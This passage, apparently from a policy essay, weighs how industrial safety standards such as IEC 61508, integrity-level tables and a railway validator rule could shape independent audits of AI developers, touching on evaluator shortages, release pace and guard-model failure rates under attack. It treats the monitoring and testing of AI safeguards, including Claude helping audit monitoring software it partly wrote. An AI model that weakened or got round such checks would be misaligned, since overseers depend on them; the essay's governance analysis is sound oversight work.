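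The accord comes closer than the laws to requiring independence. It distinguishes the staff who operate the controls from those who check them, and under it both groups' reports go to the board committee. But it would allow both groups to work for the same executive.

The rules also barely cover shared models and tools. For example, an accounting firm could audit Anthropic's monitoring software and use Claude to read the records. Even if Claude had written much of the software, the firm would comply with California's ban on auditing one's own work, because the ban applies to auditors rather than the models they use, and the firm did not build the software.

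IEC 61508 offers a partial remedy by classifying software tools according to the damage they could do. One class includes compilers and other tools whose output becomes part of the finished program, and another includes testing tools, which cannot create a fault but can fail to reveal one. For both classes, developers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it might fail. Anthropic uses Claude for both purposes, so a similar rule would require it to justify each use. That would not replace measuring Ghanem's ratio.

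### The case for copying the industrial rules

Basing audit requirements on potential harm would direct outside scrutiny to the most dangerous systems. The Illinois law bases them on revenue and computing power, so a smaller company with a dangerous model is exempt. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under IEC's consequence table, a new technology with that many deaths at stake would need an independent organization to assess its safety as well as its compliance. OpenAI's policy concerns harm to thousands of people, which falls in the table's highest grade.

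The railway rule helps in-house checkers who answer to the managers of the project they check, as Boeing's reviewers did. The 2020 aviation law helps them in part, and outside audits do not. An AI company that copied the railway rule would have a validator outside the research department give an opinion on each release. This would cost little because it changes one reporting line and may require no new staff. The chief executive could still overrule the validator.

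### Evaluators, release schedules and integrity levels

AI evaluators are scarce, and many already work with several developers. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes six people for four months. If each of the six companies that signed the accord had one such assessment for each of four major releases a year, the 24 assessments would occupy 48 people full time. Companies of this size could easily pay 48 people, but those people would cover only Apollo's specialty. AI companies also compete to hire the same people. Sharing a few evaluators among all the developers would recreate the problem that Irregular's clients had.

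AI auditors also lack common standards. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there was no agreed way to judge an AI auditor, Citizen Portal reports. She warned that a register of auditors without standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust." Rob Ellerveld, head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements.

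Accountants, however, check a company's books against rules that others wrote, while AI auditors often have only the company's own framework to check against. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) also describes outside audits of AI systems as a recent development. Bennett's objection is a good reason to write standards for audits, but a weaker argument against the railway rule, which doesn't require outside auditors.

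Fast AI releases are harder to reconcile with industrial practice. A chemical plant may run for decades after its assessment, whereas AI developers replace models within months. A company that releases a model every two months would release six between annual Illinois audits. Regulators could have outsiders assess the company's procedures once a year and a separate in-house unit assess each model before release, but employees would then make the most urgent decisions.

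The SIL table depends on numbers that AI developers do not have. Taken at face value, the 5% miss rate of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers would meet SIL 1, which allows a failure rate between 1% and 10%. To show with 95% confidence that a guard model fails less than once in 10,000 attacks, as SIL 4 requires, a tester would need about 30,000 attacks without a failure. Generating that many is easy, but they would have to resemble the attacks of real attackers, who change their methods when they find something that works.

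This objection does not apply to the consequence table, because its users only need to judge how bad an accident could be. Regulators could start with that table, but someone would have to assign the grades. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own danger thresholds and have revised their policies. California's agency or a federal task force could propose a common scale. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The task force is due to report on AI's risks around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). AI companies would have a say in California's scale, and each would have a commercial reason to prefer a lower grade for its own models.
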